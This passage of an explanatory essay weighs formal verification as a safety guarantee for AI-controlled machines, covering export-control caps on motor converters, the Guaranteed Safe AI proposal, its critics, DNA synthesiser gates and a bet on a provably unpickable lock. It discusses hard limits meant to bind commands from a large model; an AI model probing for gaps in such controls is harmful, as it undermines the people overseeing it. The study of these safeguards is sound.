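Forty volt-amperes is about the power of an old light bulb, so nearly any industrial converter meets the first condition. The category sets no minimum speed for the converter's processor.

Manufacturers have responded by capping their standard products below 600 Hz. Danfoss limits its converters to 590 Hz because of export rules, according to its manuals. Siemens limits many of its converters to 550 Hz and sells higher frequencies as a separate option that needs export approval. At 590 Hz, a two-pole motor can turn at 35,400 revolutions per minute, almost 12 times its speed on 50 Hz mains. The cap rarely matters for pumps, fans or conveyors, but it does affect the fastest milling spindles, which need 1,000 Hz to reach 60,000 revolutions per minute.

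The cap applies whether the command comes from a PLC, a person turning a knob or a large model, and enforcing it takes one comparison. The rules also cover software, codes and keys meant to unlock the higher performance, evidently because regulators saw that a software limit is reliable only to the extent that the software itself is controlled.

The precedent suits few other machines, because it works only when the dangerous use needs a frequency that ordinary uses don't. Someone can flood a street by running a pump at its normal speed. The cap also came from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it does little to protect the machine itself. A 590 Hz limit doesn't protect a pump that fails at 70 Hz, so the installer has to set a lower one.

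### Can a proof guarantee anything physical?

A broader group, including Tegmark and Omohundro, later described a family of similar methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). These methods combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. The guarantee holds relative to the model. Nora Ammann, one of the group, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she calls an essay by Andrew Dickson and the talk by Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive critiques.

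Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program but not a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80% that such a proof doesn't cover.

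The workshop saw has the same gap. The proof shows that pressing stop cuts the current to the relay's coil, but the motor keeps running if the relay's contacts have welded together. Engineers can put a second relay in series. If each relay has a one in 10,000 chance of sticking, and the faults are independent, the chance that both stick is one in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a figure like this as a quantitative guarantee if the model behind it were good enough. Dickson would call it an estimate, because nobody can prove that the faults are independent.

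Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in the room matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects. He answers that physical guarantees would require intensive and continuous inspection. That requirement is a serious problem for equipment scattered across thousands of sites. Factories inspect boilers and lifts regularly, but the inspectors look for wear, not for a hidden change to a chip.

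Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify every possible machine, because they can design machines that are easy to verify. Nor do they have to simulate every movement. His example is a weight on a spring, whose motion follows ma = −kx, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. With v for the speed, the total energy is

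E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy changes at a rate of v × (ma + kx). The equation of motion makes the bracket zero, so the energy never changes. A 1 kg weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre has 0.125 joules of energy if someone pulls it 5 cm to one side and lets go. It can therefore never travel more than 5 cm from its resting point or move faster than half a metre a second.

The one-bit scheme for balancing an unstable system came with a proof of the same kind, which showed that the deviation stays within 4 units as long as each disturbance stays within 1 unit. If a disturbance is larger than that, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Omohundro accepts that adversaries may attack such assumptions, for example by tampering with the steel in a beam during manufacturing. He wants the formal models to include these weaknesses too, but that makes the models larger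 and harder to get right.

The sharpest disagreement is over DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a synthesiser to prove its product safe for humans is asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to work out what is harmful and approve a list of sequences. The gate would only ensure that the machine makes nothing else.

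Hatfield-Dodds had good reason to read the 2023 paper as he did, since it says that synthesisers should not operate without "a proof of safety". The approved list is much more practical. Even an ATmega328P could enforce it if the board signed each approved sequence, because two seconds adds little to the hours that a synthesis takes. But the board then has to make the hard judgement, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for approval. Hatfield-Dodds raises a version of this problem when he asks how a specification could block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent engineered pandemics.

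The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, and Dickson expects it to make cars and drones safer. Ben Goldhaber, another member of the group behind the 2024 paper, points out that the paper acknowledges other possible routes to safety guarantees. The critics are right that formal verification can't guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone. But the supporters have a good case that it can guarantee narrow claims such as "this program never requests more than 590 Hz", which are all that much industrial equipment needs. Researchers still don't know how far the method can extend beyond such claims. The British government's research agency ARIA now funds tools that help teams of AI agents produce verified software and designs, and the first open question listed in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is how to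 expand the types of system that people can formally model.

### The unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in 2024 designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that this wouldn't work.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The experts must be able to study the design in advance, and the design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert seriously tries to pick one, both men give half their stakes to charity.

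A commenter asked what "picking" a lock would include, and whether a purpose-built device that works like an adjustable key would count. Another replied that finding a definition without loopholes is a large part of the challenge. The same difficulty applies to defining "safe" in the specification for a pump, which is a far more complex machine than a lock.

At these stakes, Goldhaber needed at least a one in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, to break even. In a later update, he put his chance below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. Their public exchange mentions no qualifying lock, and the first deadline is 31 December 2026. If that date passes without one, Hatfield-Dodds will win the money, but this will be only weak evidence that such a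 lock is impossible, because the bet will have failed mostly for lack of people trying.
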